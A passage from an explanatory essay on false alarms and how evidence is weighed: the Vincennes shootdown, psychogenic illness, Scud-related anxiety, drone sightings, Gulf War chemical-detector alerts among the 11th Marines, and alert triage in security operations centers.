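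The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew remembered with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The two differed on the points that made the aircraft look most dangerous.

| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | An ordinary code, of a type that airliners use |
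| Altitude around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet, descending | More than 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The false identification probably began with one operator. A ship's crew can identify aircraft by sending a radio signal that triggers a coded reply. The operator set his equipment to listen for replies from the area around the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but he did not move that area as the airliner flew on. For almost 90 seconds he was still listening to the airport, where he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14. Several of his colleagues also believed the ship's signals intelligence team had reported one, but the team denied doing so. The crew thus seemed to have two sources for the F-14, although neither had identified the airliner.

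In the last minute, a petty officer who was following the aircraft used every gap in the conversation on the internal circuit to announce that it was losing altitude, and by the end he was shouting. Three other crew members supported him, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain's adviser on air defense passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The regional commander had already agreed that the captain could fire if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he had no time to verify the identification, so his agreement did not confirm it.

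At least one officer on the Vincennes jumped up and called out, correctly, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On another American ship, the USS Sides, Commander Carlson decided that it was an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information. His report might have been the most useful of all because it would have drawn on a different ship's radar.

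It remains uncertain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. Similarly, pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. The investigators also considered simpler errors. The petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height half a minute after the missiles struck, as it fell into the sea.

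The Naval History and Heritage Command favors another explanation, which *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also examines. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474, but the computers changed it to 4131 to match the number used by the Sides. The computers later gave 4474 to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, someone truthfully told him that it was descending at 450 knots. Official investigators found that the computers had not confused the two tracks, but a person can ask about an old number without any computer error. The investigators' timeline shows an operator briefly selecting track 4474, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is much closer to the speed the crew reported than the airliner's 380 knots.

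The jet could explain the wrong speed and descent, but it can't explain why the crew had identified an F-14 several minutes earlier. It may not explain every report of falling altitude either, since some of the people who gave them were watching the airliner's track. Scenario fulfillment and a mix-up over numbers could both have happened, because a crew that was sure it faced an attacking fighter had little reason to question a report that fitted that belief.

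Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The general in charge of American forces in the region thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had ignored repeated warnings and had come from a military airfield. These facts were true but weak evidence of an attack, because an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would also have left that airfield and flown toward the ship, and its pilots might well have been too busy to monitor the warning frequencies.

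This case differs from automation bias because the machine was right. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. He relied on people who reported what they thought the machine showed.

### Illness that spreads by sight

Civilians who fear poison may interpret their own ambiguous symptoms as signs of an attack. In mass psychogenic illness, symptoms spread quickly through a close-knit group, but doctors can find no physical cause. The people affected really do feel ill. Outbreaks often start with a smell, a sound or a suspicious substance.

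*Mass Psychogenic Illness* (Tarafder, Khan and colleagues, 2016) describes an outbreak at a girls' school in Gopalganj, Bangladesh, in April 2013. A few girls felt unwell soon after the school handed out cake. Teachers took them to the headmaster's room, and others began to feel sick as the news spread. Some students who helped carry their classmates to hospital also fell ill. Relatives, politicians and reporters crowded into the hospital, television channels broadcast news of a mysterious illness, and a false rumor spread that two or three students had died.

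The hospital admitted 93 students. The researchers asked them what they had been exposed to and when they had started to feel ill, and the answers could overlap.

| Exposure or circumstance | Share of the 93 students |
|---|---|
| Ate the cake | 98% |
| Noticed an odd smell or taste | 88% |
| Felt ill while helping sick classmates to hospital | 63% |
| Felt ill just from seeing sick students at school | 20% |
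| Felt ill at home while watching the news on television | 11% |

More than half of the students left the hospital within six hours, although 18% became ill again and returned. Tests of the cake found no link to a toxin or an infection, and teachers and other students who had eaten it stayed well. Tarafder and colleagues concluded that the outbreak was psychogenic. About 83% of the parents and guardians thought an unknown poison in the cake was to blame.

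Taking students to hospital was the safe choice, but it also spread the alarm. Helpers saw the sick students up close, and everyone else saw that adults were taking the danger seriously. Emergency crews can also spread alarm by wearing protective suits. They can't wait for laboratory results before protecting themselves, but onlookers may reasonably infer that somebody has already found a poison.

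### Missiles without gas

In January and February 1991, Iraq attacked Israel with missiles that many Israelis expected to carry nerve gas. The government had given people gas masks and automatic injectors of atropine, a drug that counteracts nerve agents. *Medical and Surgical Issues in the Persian Gulf War* (2012) counts 18 attacks with 40 missiles, all conventional. Ambulance responses rose 4.4-fold.

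In a widely cited 1991 paper in an Israeli medical journal, Karsenty and colleagues counted 1,059 people who came to emergency rooms because of the attacks.

| Main reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Injured directly by the attacks | 234 | 22% |
| Acute anxiety | 544 | 51% |
| Injected atropine although there was no gas | 230 | 22% |
| Other indirect causes, such as falls on the way to shelter | 51 | 5% |

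The exact numbers are uncertain. The human-rights organization Middle East Watch warned that Israeli authorities' casualty totals changed during the war for no clear reason and could not be fully reconciled. But even a fairly large error would not change the broad result that most of these patients had no injury from a missile.

Some of these patients may have been terrified by the missiles exploding in Israeli cities without believing that there was gas, so it would be wrong to call them all false alarms. The 230 atropine injections are the clearest responses to a false threat. Atropine causes a racing heart, a dry mouth and blurred vision, and someone who had injected it out of fear could mistake these effects for poisoning, much as the Maddox's crew mistook the sound of their own ship's turns for torpedoes.

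The population as a whole did not panic either. *Israeli psychological casualties of the Persian Gulf war* (1991) found that people could generally still function, even if they had been injured or had lost their homes. The harm was still serious for some. According to JTA's *Scud attack may have been deadlier than first thought*, 147 people in Israel died on 18 January, the day of the first attack, 58% more than on the same day a year earlier. No missile had hit any of them directly. A difference of more than 50 deaths is unlikely to be due to chance, but comparing two days can't establish the cause. The researchers thought stress had probably contributed but emphasized that they had no definitive answer.

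### Drones over New Jersey and Europe

In late 2024, residents of New Jersey began reporting large drones at night. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, about 100 of which produced leads it considered worth pursuing. In a joint statement on 16 December, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of Defense said that the sightings so far were a mix of lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars. They had found nothing they considered a threat to national security or public safety. In January 2025, the White House said that the FAA had approved many of the drones for research and other purposes.

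The 100 leads were reports that seemed to deserve investigation, not confirmed drones. The 5,000 tips were not independent evidence, because news reports had sent people outside to look at a sky full of air traffic. If one in 2,000 of New Jersey's more than nine million residents had reported an airplane as a suspicious drone, that alone would have produced over 4,500 tips.

Europe had stronger grounds for concern, because about 20 Russian drones had entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and Polish and allied forces had shot some of them down. Less than two weeks later, Copenhagen airport closed for nearly four hours after reports of drones, and sightings followed at airports and military bases in several countries. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch later reviewed about 60 incidents in 11 countries and found no conclusive evidence of a drone in most of them.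 Drones may still have been present in those cases, because small drones are hard to detect and leave few traces. At the end of 2025, Danish authorities had still not publicly identified who was behind the Copenhagen incident.

The European cases are harder to judge than the American ones because a real drone was more likely to begin with. After the incursion into Poland, it was sensible to take a sighting near a military base seriously. But when an airport closes as a precaution, the closure makes the news, and people elsewhere may treat it as proof that drones were there.

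### When the danger is real

Critics object that "mass hysteria" is often a convenient label for an illness that nobody has investigated properly. Faust and Brilliant raised this concern in a 1981 paper on low-level pollution that Tarafder and colleagues cite. The label can be especially tempting when the patients are schoolgirls, because textbooks describe psychogenic outbreaks as mostly affecting young people and females. An employer or a government responsible for a leak also has an obvious reason to prefer a psychological explanation.

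One debated example is Camelford, England, where in 1988 a driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminum sulfate into the wrong tank at a water works. Everyone agrees that the water was contaminated, but the cause of the lasting symptoms that some residents reported is disputed. In a 1995 paper, the psychiatrists David and Wessely attributed them largely to anxiety, but many residents rejected this explanation. A real exposure can make some people ill and frighten others, so investigators may need to reach different conclusions about different patients.

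Exposure and fear do leave different patterns, although each piece of evidence has its limits.

| Evidence | Suggests a physical exposure | Suggests social spread |
|---|---|---|
| Who falls ill | Illness follows the dose, even among people who knew nothing of the danger | Illness follows friendships, sight and news, even among people with no exposure |
| Timing | The delay fits a known substance | Symptoms begin soon after seeing or hearing about other patients |
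| Medical findings | Measurable signs that fit the substance | Varied symptoms with normal findings |
| After separation | Recovery depends on the dose and treatment | Many people recover soon after leaving the group |

The most useful people to study are those whose exposure and beliefs don't match. Illness among students who unknowingly ate a different cake would suggest social spread, whereas if a teacher fell ill after eating the suspect cake and hearing nothing about the outbreak, that would suggest that the cake was the cause.

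By this standard, the evidence from Gopalganj is suggestive but incomplete. The students who became ill while watching television look like clear cases of social spread, but nearly all of the 93 patients had eaten the cake, so a slow-acting toxin could have affected those students too. Some food toxins cause stomach pain within a few hours and wear off within a day, but they typically also cause vomiting, and only eight students vomited. The teachers and classmates who ate the same cake and stayed healthy are better evidence of social spread, but Tarafder and colleagues don't report how many there were or compare how much each person ate.

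A negative laboratory test should reassure investigators only if it would probably have found the substance. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a poison caused an outbreak. If the laboratory would detect 90% of the plausible poisons and never gives a false positive, a negative result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would detect only 30% of them, the chance is still about 15%.

Reported attacks need the same kind of test. Herrick suggested searching for wreckage the next morning, which could have provided evidence independent of anyone's expectations. A thorough search that found nothing would have been strong evidence against a battle in which the Navy believed it had sunk two boats, but much weaker evidence against an attack by a single boat that fired one torpedo and escaped.

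## Chemical alarms in the 1991 Gulf War

A suspected gas attack should be easier to check than a torpedo attack at night, because troops carry instruments that can test the air. In early 1991, the American forces preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait had several kinds of these instruments. They also had good reason to expect gas, because Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own citizens, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that Iraqi forces in the area had such weapons.

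The 11th Marines, an artillery regiment of more than 3,600 people that supported the 1st Marine Division, recorded many chemical alarms. Some veterans later suspected that chemical exposure had made them ill, so the Department of Defense investigated the alarms. It published an interim report in 1998 and a final one in 2001.

### Five detectors and what else set them off

The Marines had five main detectors. Their sensitivity figures come from the Department of Defense's final report and are for nerve-agent vapor. A lower number means a more sensitive detector.

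| Detector | What it was for | Least vapor it could detect (mg per cubic meter) | Response time | What else could set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M8A1 alarm | Automatic warning of nerve agent in the air | 0.1 to 0.2 | Up to 2 minutes | Smoke, engine exhaust, burning fuel, aftershave |
| M256 kit | Testing the air by hand | 0.005 | 15 minutes | Petroleum, smoke, expired chemicals in the kit |
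| Chemical Agent Monitor | Finding contamination on people and equipment at close range | 0.1 or less | Up to 1 minute | Polluted air, instant noodles |
| XM21 | Scanning for clouds up to three miles away | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Probably smoke and dust, low battery power |
| Fox vehicle, sampling the air | Finding liquid agent on the ground | 62 | Up to 45 seconds | Oil smoke, tear gas |

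The M256 kit could detect lower concentrations of vapor than the other detectors, but its design made false alarms likely as it aged. It contained an enzyme that turned a paper patch from white to blue. Nerve agent stops the enzyme from working, so a patch that stayed white indicated nerve agent. In an old kit, the enzyme might already have stopped working, and the patch would stay white even in clean air. This is a sensible way for a detector to fail, since a worn-out kit gives a false alarm instead of a false all clear. One platoon commander had seen so many false positives that he ran at least six tests after every alert. But if his kits were all equally old, the repeat tests could all have given the same false positive.

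The Fox, an armored vehicle with a mass spectrometer on board, gave relatively few false alarms in oil smoke, so Marines trusted it to confirm or overrule the other detectors. But when it sampled the air, it was 12,400 times less sensitive to nerve agent than the M256 kit. A sarin concentration of 1 milligram per cubic meter was 200 times what the M256 kit needed to detect it, at least five times what the M8A1 needed, and less than 2% of what the Fox needed. According to the Department of Defense, the Fox could miss concentrations high enough to cause casualties.

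Because the Fox would probably have missed an attack, the lack of an alarm from it was almost worthless as evidence of clean air. One artillery battery nevertheless relied on it after a Fox crew said that only the Fox was reliable in oil smoke. The battery stopped using its M256 kits, which raised too many alarms.

The Marines had little chance to learn any of this beforehand, because the Fox, the XM21 and the Chemical Agent Monitor reached the division only days or weeks before the ground campaign. The regiment's commander said his Marines did not know that oil fires could set off every detector they had.

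### From the alarm to the "all clear"

The military had four levels of chemical protection. Marines wore a protective suit at the first level, then added overboots at the second, a mask with a hood at the third, and rubber gloves at the fourth. Most of the regiment wore at least the suit and overboots throughout the ground campaign, so an alert usually meant adding the mask and gloves.

An alert could start with a detector, a smell, odd smoke or incoming fire. Someone called "gas" over the radio, and everyone who heard it put on a mask. The unit that raised the alert was supposed to send an NBC-1 report, a message in a standard written format that gave the time, place and nature of the threat. Survey teams then tested the air. If they found nothing, one or more Marines removed their masks while others watched them for symptoms, a step known as selective unmasking. If those Marines stayed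 well, the commander announced the "all clear".

The Department of Defense's *Incident E*, a chapter of the final report that covers three incidents, describes the alert of 24 February, which followed this sequence closely. At 3:07 p.m. the XM21 signaled nerve agent, at about the time a few shells burst high in the air and released white smoke. The regiment put on masks. Marines at several positions ran M256 tests, and a Fox drove around the area, but neither the tests nor the Fox detected any agent. Witnesses saw birds flying normally. A corporal who had left his mask in his vehicle ran back for it with his eyes shut and had no symptoms. The all clear came 34 minutes after the alarm, according to the log, although one officer remembered wearing his mask for more than an hour.

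Selective unmasking worked better for nerve agent than for mustard, a blister agent. Nerve agent acts quickly, but the symptoms of mustard normally take at least four hours to appear. A Marine who felt well after a few minutes without a mask could rule out a dangerous dose of nerve agent, but not of mustard.

### How many incidents there were, and how the verdicts changed

A 2001 Department of Defense count listed 17 incidents over 45 days. Six came in the second half of January, as the air campaign began, and ten came on 24 to 26 February, during the ground campaign. The last was a Marine's report of suspicious shells found around 2 March. The clustering is consistent with false alarms caused by oil smoke, new detectors and anxious crews, but real attacks would also have been most likely on those days.

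The regiment's battalions also differed in how many alerts they started. The Department of Defense compared 13 alerts for *11th Marines* (1998) and found that the 1st Battalion had started the most. One officer called the battalion diligent and quick to put on full protection. Its commander had not thought at the time that it was raising more alarms than others. The investigators chose this regiment because its records seemed to contain unusually many alerts, but the department admits in the report that nobody had verified this statistically.

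The verdicts in the two reports concern whether a chemical agent was present near the regiment:

| Verdict | 1998 report | 2001 report |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 0 | 2 |
| Unlikely | 18 | 13 |
| Indeterminate | 0 | 2 |
| Likely or definitely | 0 | 0 |

The Department of Defense's *List of New Information and Significant Changes* explains the differences. The investigators dropped two incidents because they did not involve suspected chemical attacks on the regiment, and they added the one from March. They changed their assessment of two January artillery attacks to "definitely not" after further interviews. They replaced "unlikely" with "indeterminate" for two other alerts because they had too little information.

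That last change corrected a mistake in reasoning. In 1998, the investigators had called seven poorly documented incidents "unlikely" because they found no evidence of casualties or of a weapon that could have delivered gas. A lack of evidence means little if hardly any records survive and witnesses can't remember the event. Even so, none of the changes moved an incident closer to a confirmed attack.

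### The artillery raid of 20 to 21 January

The first American ground action of the war shows how hard it can be to establish what happened during an alarm. On the night of 20 January, a battery moved to the Saudi border to shell Iraqi positions, with its command post almost four miles behind the guns. The Department of Defense's *Narrative* reconstructs the night from logs and from interviews conducted years later.

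At 11:44 p.m., a few Iraqi shells landed in the area. At 1:33 a.m., the command post recorded "Gas attack, burning fuel fumes", and Marines there put on their masks. At 2:00 a.m., it recorded an all clear and a negative M256 test. The battery fired 84 rounds at 3:15 a.m. and left.

The people at the command post agreed that something had been in the air, but on little else.

| Witness | What they smelled or felt | M256 results they remembered |
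|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer who raised the alert | Sulfur, according to his first interview; CS, a tear gas, according to his second | None described |
| Communications officer standing with him | A strong smell of sulfur | One positive for nerve agent, then almost certainly a negative |
| Battalion commander | Rotten eggs, and definitely not CS | None described |
| Senior operations officer | Choking, unlike either CS or rotten eggs | All negative |
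| Radio operator who ran some of the tests | No smell described | Two or three positives for nerve agent |

Witnesses disagreed about whether the raiders had an automatic alarm with them. The radio operator remembered M8A1 alarms sounding repeatedly. Others said the force had not set any up, and some thought the noise might have given away their position. The investigators suggested the operator had confused this raid with a later one. He also thought the alert had come 15 to 20 minutes after the shelling, but according to the logs the gap was an hour and 49 minutes.

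That gap weakens the link between the shells and the smell. The investigators calculated that the wind would have carried any gas from the shells past the command post within minutes, and more than a mile to the west. The battery commander judged from the sound that the shells were 122 mm. Iraq had nerve-agent rockets of that size, but inspectors after the war found no chemical artillery shells of that size. Nobody had the serious symptoms that a chemical agent strong enough to smell would probably have caused.

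The investigators rated the presence of a chemical agent or tear gas as unlikely, but they never identified the smell. The shells might have released hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs, from decaying matter in the ground, but no evidence confirmed this. The senior operations officer had a sore throat for up to a week, so the alert was more than imagination, but as with the students in Gopalganj, what he felt did not establish the cause.

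The account became more definite as it moved away from the command post. The regiment's chemical-defense officer was not on the raid but reported up the chain of command that it had involved CS. Days later, the battalion commander heard that the smell had come from an enemy site that coalition aircraft had bombed. The nearest plausible air strike had been more than 30 miles away and six hours earlier.

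The battery commander reacted differently to the same alert. When the command post radioed him that somebody had smelled something, he did not order his Marines to mask, and none of them reported symptoms to him. He was almost four miles away, so this may have been a reasonable judgment about his own position rather than distrust of the alarm.

### The XM21 that sounded for an hour

After that raid, the regiment's chemical-defense officer began sending its only XM21 with the raiding parties. The XM21 was an experimental device that analyzed infrared radiation from distant clouds. It sounded an alarm on what was probably the next raid, near Khafji on 23 January.

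The operator checked the air with an M256 kit and a Chemical Agent Monitor, and both were negative. He reset the XM21, but it sounded again a few minutes later, and another M256 test was negative. The alarms continued for an hour while his tests found nothing. At some point he disconnected the external alarm, and finally he switched off the XM21. He blamed exhaust, dust or artillery smoke. A weak vehicle battery could also have set off the XM21.

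The operator had checked the first alarms and kept testing before he gave up. His behavior is closer to that of Manzey and colleagues' students, who usually checked alarms when they could, than to textbook alarm fatigue. But his check was weak because the XM21 scanned for clouds up to three miles away, while the other detectors tested the air around him. A real cloud passing at a distance would have produced the same results he got. It was too dark to see what the XM21 was pointing at, and the investigators could not rule out a distant cloud.

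The operator first placed the incident during the ground campaign in February, but the investigators inferred that it happened in January because the XM21 had been with another battalion in February. He also said at first that his unit had not increased its protection, and later said that it had. The alarms do not appear in any log, and the chemical-defense officer could not remember hearing about them.

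That other battalion also put the XM21 into storage before the ground campaign ended, because closer-range detectors kept failing to confirm its alarms. This surprised an expert who had helped to introduce the device. In laboratory tests, it had distinguished chemical agents from the other substances the testers tried, but those tests could not show how it would perform with a weak vehicle battery in heavy oil smoke.

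### Three alarms in two hours

On 25 February, the second day of the ground campaign, the regiment moved through smoke from burning oil wells that blocked out the daylight. Three incidents followed within two hours. The Department of Defense's *Incident H*, another chapter of the final report, covers all three.

At 5:38 p.m., several units reported that incoming artillery shells contained gas. Most had no evidence beyond the shelling. One battalion's Chemical Agent Monitor indicated nerve agent, but later tests did not. Another battalion stayed in masks for hours. A medical corpsman there said that a sergeant had tested the air and found mustard, but the sergeant said that he had run no tests. He had reported gas because a shell was smoking, and others had later told him that an agent was present.

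Shortly after 6 p.m., an M8A1 alarm sounded in a battery that had just reached its new position. No shells had landed nearby. A platoon commander ran six to twelve M256 tests, and several of the first were positive for nerve agent. He remembered thinking, "Man, I'm glad I'm suited." His later tests were all negative. The battery's other platoon heard no alert but masked because its commander saw infantry wearing masks. All of that commander's tests were negative.

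The investigators thought nerve agent was unlikely but said they could not rule it out because two kinds of detector had given positive results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same smoke can affect both detectors. If smoke that sets off an M8A1 also causes a positive result on the M256 kit nine times in ten, and real nerve agent always triggers both, the second positive multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.1. The nine-in-ten figure is an illustration, since nobody measured how often the same smoke affected both.

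At 7:08 p.m., a Fox crew reported possible mustard. The task force's chemical-defense officer relayed this as lewisite, a different blister agent that inspectors never found in Iraq's arsenal. According to the Department of Defense's *The Fox Alert (February 25)*, he also arranged an order to mask that did not mention a possible attack, to avoid panic. Many listeners concluded that there had been a real attack. A wartime log released by the Department of Defense (1996) records lewisite at 7:18 p.m. and, within about an hour, a message from the division calling it a false alarm.

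### Radio discipline and fear of gas

The investigators' best-supported explanation for the number of alerts is that units repeated them over the regiment's radio network. Artillery units had to support the whole division, so they listened to all of its networks and repeated what they heard. Many alerts did not include the sender's name or location, and few were followed by an NBC-1 report, so one alert could sound like several as it circulated. A Marine described it as "kind of like a chain reaction, word spread, people ran around".

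The military also had no procedure for distinguishing a confirmed attack from a precaution, so a Marine who shouted "gas" to warn the people nearby could cause units miles away to mask. Evidence that justifies putting on a mask can be too weak to justify warning an entire division. If 100 people near suspicious smoke mask for half an hour, a false alarm results in 50 person-hours of work in masks. If 3,600 people mask, the total is 1,800 person-hours, but a real cloud might still threaten only the first 100 people. A message with a location would have let the others judge for themselves whether to mask.

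Artillery crews also had reasons to be cautious. They stayed in one place longer than the infantry, which gave them more time to notice odd smoke and made it easier to put on gas masks. Some believed Iraq would target them first. They had trained for months to survive gas, and one member of the regiment thought this had left them "a little anxious". A battery commander's journal for 17 January describes Marines diving into holes when they heard a sonic boom.

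Particular alerts are harder to attribute to expectation. After an intelligence warning on 30 January that Iraq might use chemical weapons that evening, someone in one battalion called "gas". The battalion's leaders never found out why. Its second-in-command remembered two shells that glowed and gave off fumes, possibly faulty smoke shells. Its commander thought a radio operator had misheard a message, while another officer remembered a battery reporting smoke. The warning probably made everyone readier to believe the call, but the evidence doesn't show what prompted it.

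On 26 February, yellow smoke set off another alert. A chemical-defense officer said intelligence had linked yellow markers to Iraqi chemical attacks, and the investigators concluded that earlier intelligence had probably contributed to the alert. But they couldn't find any report linking yellow smoke to such attacks. The officer who raised the alert said he had never heard of a link. He had seen unfamiliar smoke and reported gas as a precaution. Expectation may explain why others believed the alert, but his account doesn't suggest that it led him to raise the alarm, except as part of a general fear of gas.

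There is even less direct evidence for stress and fatigue. The investigators called stress a natural reaction to incoming fire and poor visibility, and the regiment's chemical-defense officer partly blamed fatigue for the missing NBC-1 reports, but nobody measured either. An account from the Marine Corps Association describes a gun crew on an artillery raid who had waited nine hours in the cold, with half of them awake at a time. Research on sleep loss suggests that such conditions would have reduced discriminability, but blaming any one alert on tiredness would be a guess.

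The clearest sign of alarm fatigue is that many Marine units left their M8A1 alarms behind or turned them off before entering Kuwait. After the positive Chemical Agent Monitor reading on 25 February, one battalion commander took off his own mask to show that the air was safe. He thought matters were getting out of control and told his batteries to put on full protection in future only if he ordered it. Other commanders made similar rules about alerts from outside their own units. These rules reduced needless masking but risked delaying the response to a real attack.

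### The case that some alarms were real

Gunnery Sergeant George Grass, who commanded the Fox, took its 25 February alarm seriously, as did the task force's commander and chemical-defense officer, who both believed that an agent had been present. According to *Suspected Chemical Incidents 'Unlikely,' Reports Conclude*, from the military news service DVIDS, Grass's mass spectrometer signaled a blister agent for several minutes.

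The investigators replied that the crew had not obtained a full chemical spectrum, that M256 tests were negative and that Marines had unmasked safely. The last two points are weaker evidence against mustard than against nerve agent. The M256 kit needed 400 times as much mustard as nerve agent to react, and a short period without masks would not have revealed mustard's delayed effects. The lack of casualties over the following days is better evidence. On 11 March, the regiment's surgeon reported no serious injuries and no medical evacuations.

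A full spectrum could have helped settle the matter. In another case described by DVIDS, a Fox sounded an alarm for the nerve agent cyclosarin, but spectrum analysis and tests at three independent laboratories identified the substance as CS. The same tests could have confirmed a nerve agent if one had been present.

The investigators also said they had no alternative explanation for what one veteran described, and called him articulate and emphatic. He remembered unloading shells marked "Gas-VX", after the nerve agent VX, from a captured Iraqi howitzer. Other witnesses saw no such markings, and inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had loaded VX into artillery shells.

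The *Riegle Report* (1994), named after Senator Donald Riegle, made a broader case that chemical or biological exposure might explain Gulf War illnesses, and collected veterans' accounts of direct exposure. These accounts deserve attention, particularly when several people noticed symptoms or smells before hearing an alarm, but they can't be treated as independent when the witnesses heard the same radio alerts. Many people can also have real illnesses without sharing a chemical cause.

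In January 1991, Czech chemical-defense troops reported low levels of nerve agent and mustard in northern Saudi Arabia. American officials later considered the detections credible but could not identify a source. The Department of Defense's *Case Narratives* list a separate investigation of these and French detections. The Czech reports make it harder to dismiss every wartime alarm as a mistake, but they did not come from the 11th Marines' positions, so they provide little evidence about what set off the regiment's detectors.

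In March 1991, American troops blew up rockets at Khamisiyah, in southern Iraq, without knowing that some contained nerve agent. The Department of Defense publicly acknowledged this only in 1996. It accepts that the demolition may have exposed service members to low levels of agent. In 2000, it revised its account using new information about where troops had been and a new model of the affected area.

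The Khamisiyah demolition came too late to explain the alarms of January and February, but it weakens the investigators' frequent argument that agents were probably absent because nobody became seriously ill. If low-level exposure could occur there without an obvious wave of casualties, it could in principle have occurred elsewhere. The lack of casualties is therefore strong evidence against a large gas attack on the 11th Marines, but much weaker evidence against traces of agent in the air.

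Khamisiyah also gave veterans a reason to doubt the department's judgment of its own conduct. The department had an interest in concluding that the alarms were false, because it had chosen the detectors, trained the Marines and commanded the operation, and a finding of exposure could have supported claims for compensation. However, a presidential board oversaw the investigations, the reports include evidence that contradicts their verdicts, and the final report made two verdicts less certain. For the 1998 report, investigators reached 69 of the 81 witnesses they had selected, but they could not recover air samples that nobody had collected or kept.

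### What the military learned

The department's first recommendations concerned the alerts. A warning should identify its source and location, and troops need to know whether it reports a confirmed attack or is a precaution. The Marines had learned to send an NBC-1 report, but many did not send one under fire, so more training in the same procedure may not be enough.

The department also wanted manuals to explain what each detector could and could not do. A Fox crew, for example, could use a sampling wheel to pick up agent from the ground, where it would probably be more concentrated than in the air. Better records would also help, because investigators spent years trying to establish facts that a few lines written at the time could have settled, such as whether the January raiders had an M8A1 with them.

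Finally, the troops needed to hear the results. The Department of Defense's *Capabilities and Limitations* warns that poor feedback leads to speculation, anxiety and mistaken reports of exposure. The battalion commander was told that bombing had caused the smell on the raid, but apparently nobody had checked that explanation.

The department did not settle who should decide when to mask. If every unit responds to every alert, false alarms slow the advance and exhaust the troops, and in hotter weather the suits could have caused heat casualties. If a unit waits for its commander's approval, it avoids many of these problems, but the commander may be busy or out of contact during a real gas attack.

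## Intrusion alerts in security operations centers

An analyst who doubts an intrusion alert can usually search the network's records hours later, whereas a Marine who doubted a gas alarm had to test the air before the wind moved it on. Manzey and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who can check alarms rarely stop responding to them unless they are very busy and nearly all the alarms are false. Analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) often work under both conditions.

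### How analysts decide whether an alarm is real

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Most of these teams used a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from many tools. It raises an alarm when they match a rule, which someone on the team has usually written. An analyst then searches the logs to find out, for example, whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server.

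Judging an alert often requires knowledge that isn't in the logs. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company until someone found out that the customer had just bought that company. Another team saw a flood of unfamiliar network messages that the network engineers at the next desks couldn't explain. The messages came from a new security tool that had gone live without anyone telling the SOC.

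Analysts also have reasons to report alarms they doubt are real attacks. Some SOCs monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and their analysts usually can't block an attack themselves, so they notify the customer, who decides what to do. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to pass on an alarm, so they passed on many to be safe. This lenient response criterion suits the analyst, who would be blamed for a miss, while the customer spends time on the false reports. Other SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick decisions over careful checking.

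### False alarms and benign triggers

A lead analyst in the same study said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The researchers asked what analysts meant by this and found that they used "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the detector reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the detector correctly finds what its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may flag computers running an outdated version of Java, but a company may have hundreds because its older software needs that version. Most of the "99%" seemed to be benign triggers.

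False alarms and benign triggers are both harmless events that a detector flags, so both lower its precision. An engineer can prevent a false alarm by writing a better rule. A benign trigger comes from a rule that already works, and only someone who knows the organization can tell that the activity is harmless. That person can tell the software to ignore the activity in future, but such exceptions tend to pile up and stay in place, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). An intruder who later does the same thing as the harmless program may then go unnoticed.

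Some alarms are hard to put in either group. "Drop table" is a command that deletes part of a database, and attackers sometimes try to enter it through a website's forms. One customer sold a product called a drop table, probably a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm. The product name matched the detector's rule exactly, but it wasn't a database command. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

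### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

Figures on alert overload often come from surveys, such as one of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt that their team was overwhelmed. Such surveys don't establish what the alerts were. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115,617,526 alerts that one network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They also read the security operations center's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. Eleven of those attacks fell within the period of the alert data.

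The tool raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. Between those periods, the SOC introduced a system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses. Blocking an address should prevent later alerts from it, which may explain part of the fall. Yang and colleagues identified what caused the roughly 14 million alerts in the later period.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
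|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

This detector's precision is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as threats, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Failed attempts are real hostile acts, so an analyst who reports one hasn't made a mistake, but most need no response. Authorized attack simulations by outside testers produced nearly one in five alerts. The researchers identified failed attempts from the automatic blocking system's records, so the share of alerts attributed to them is only as reliable as that system's decisions. Two of the SOC's analysts helped identify the benign triggers, but almost a quarter of the alerts still had no known cause.

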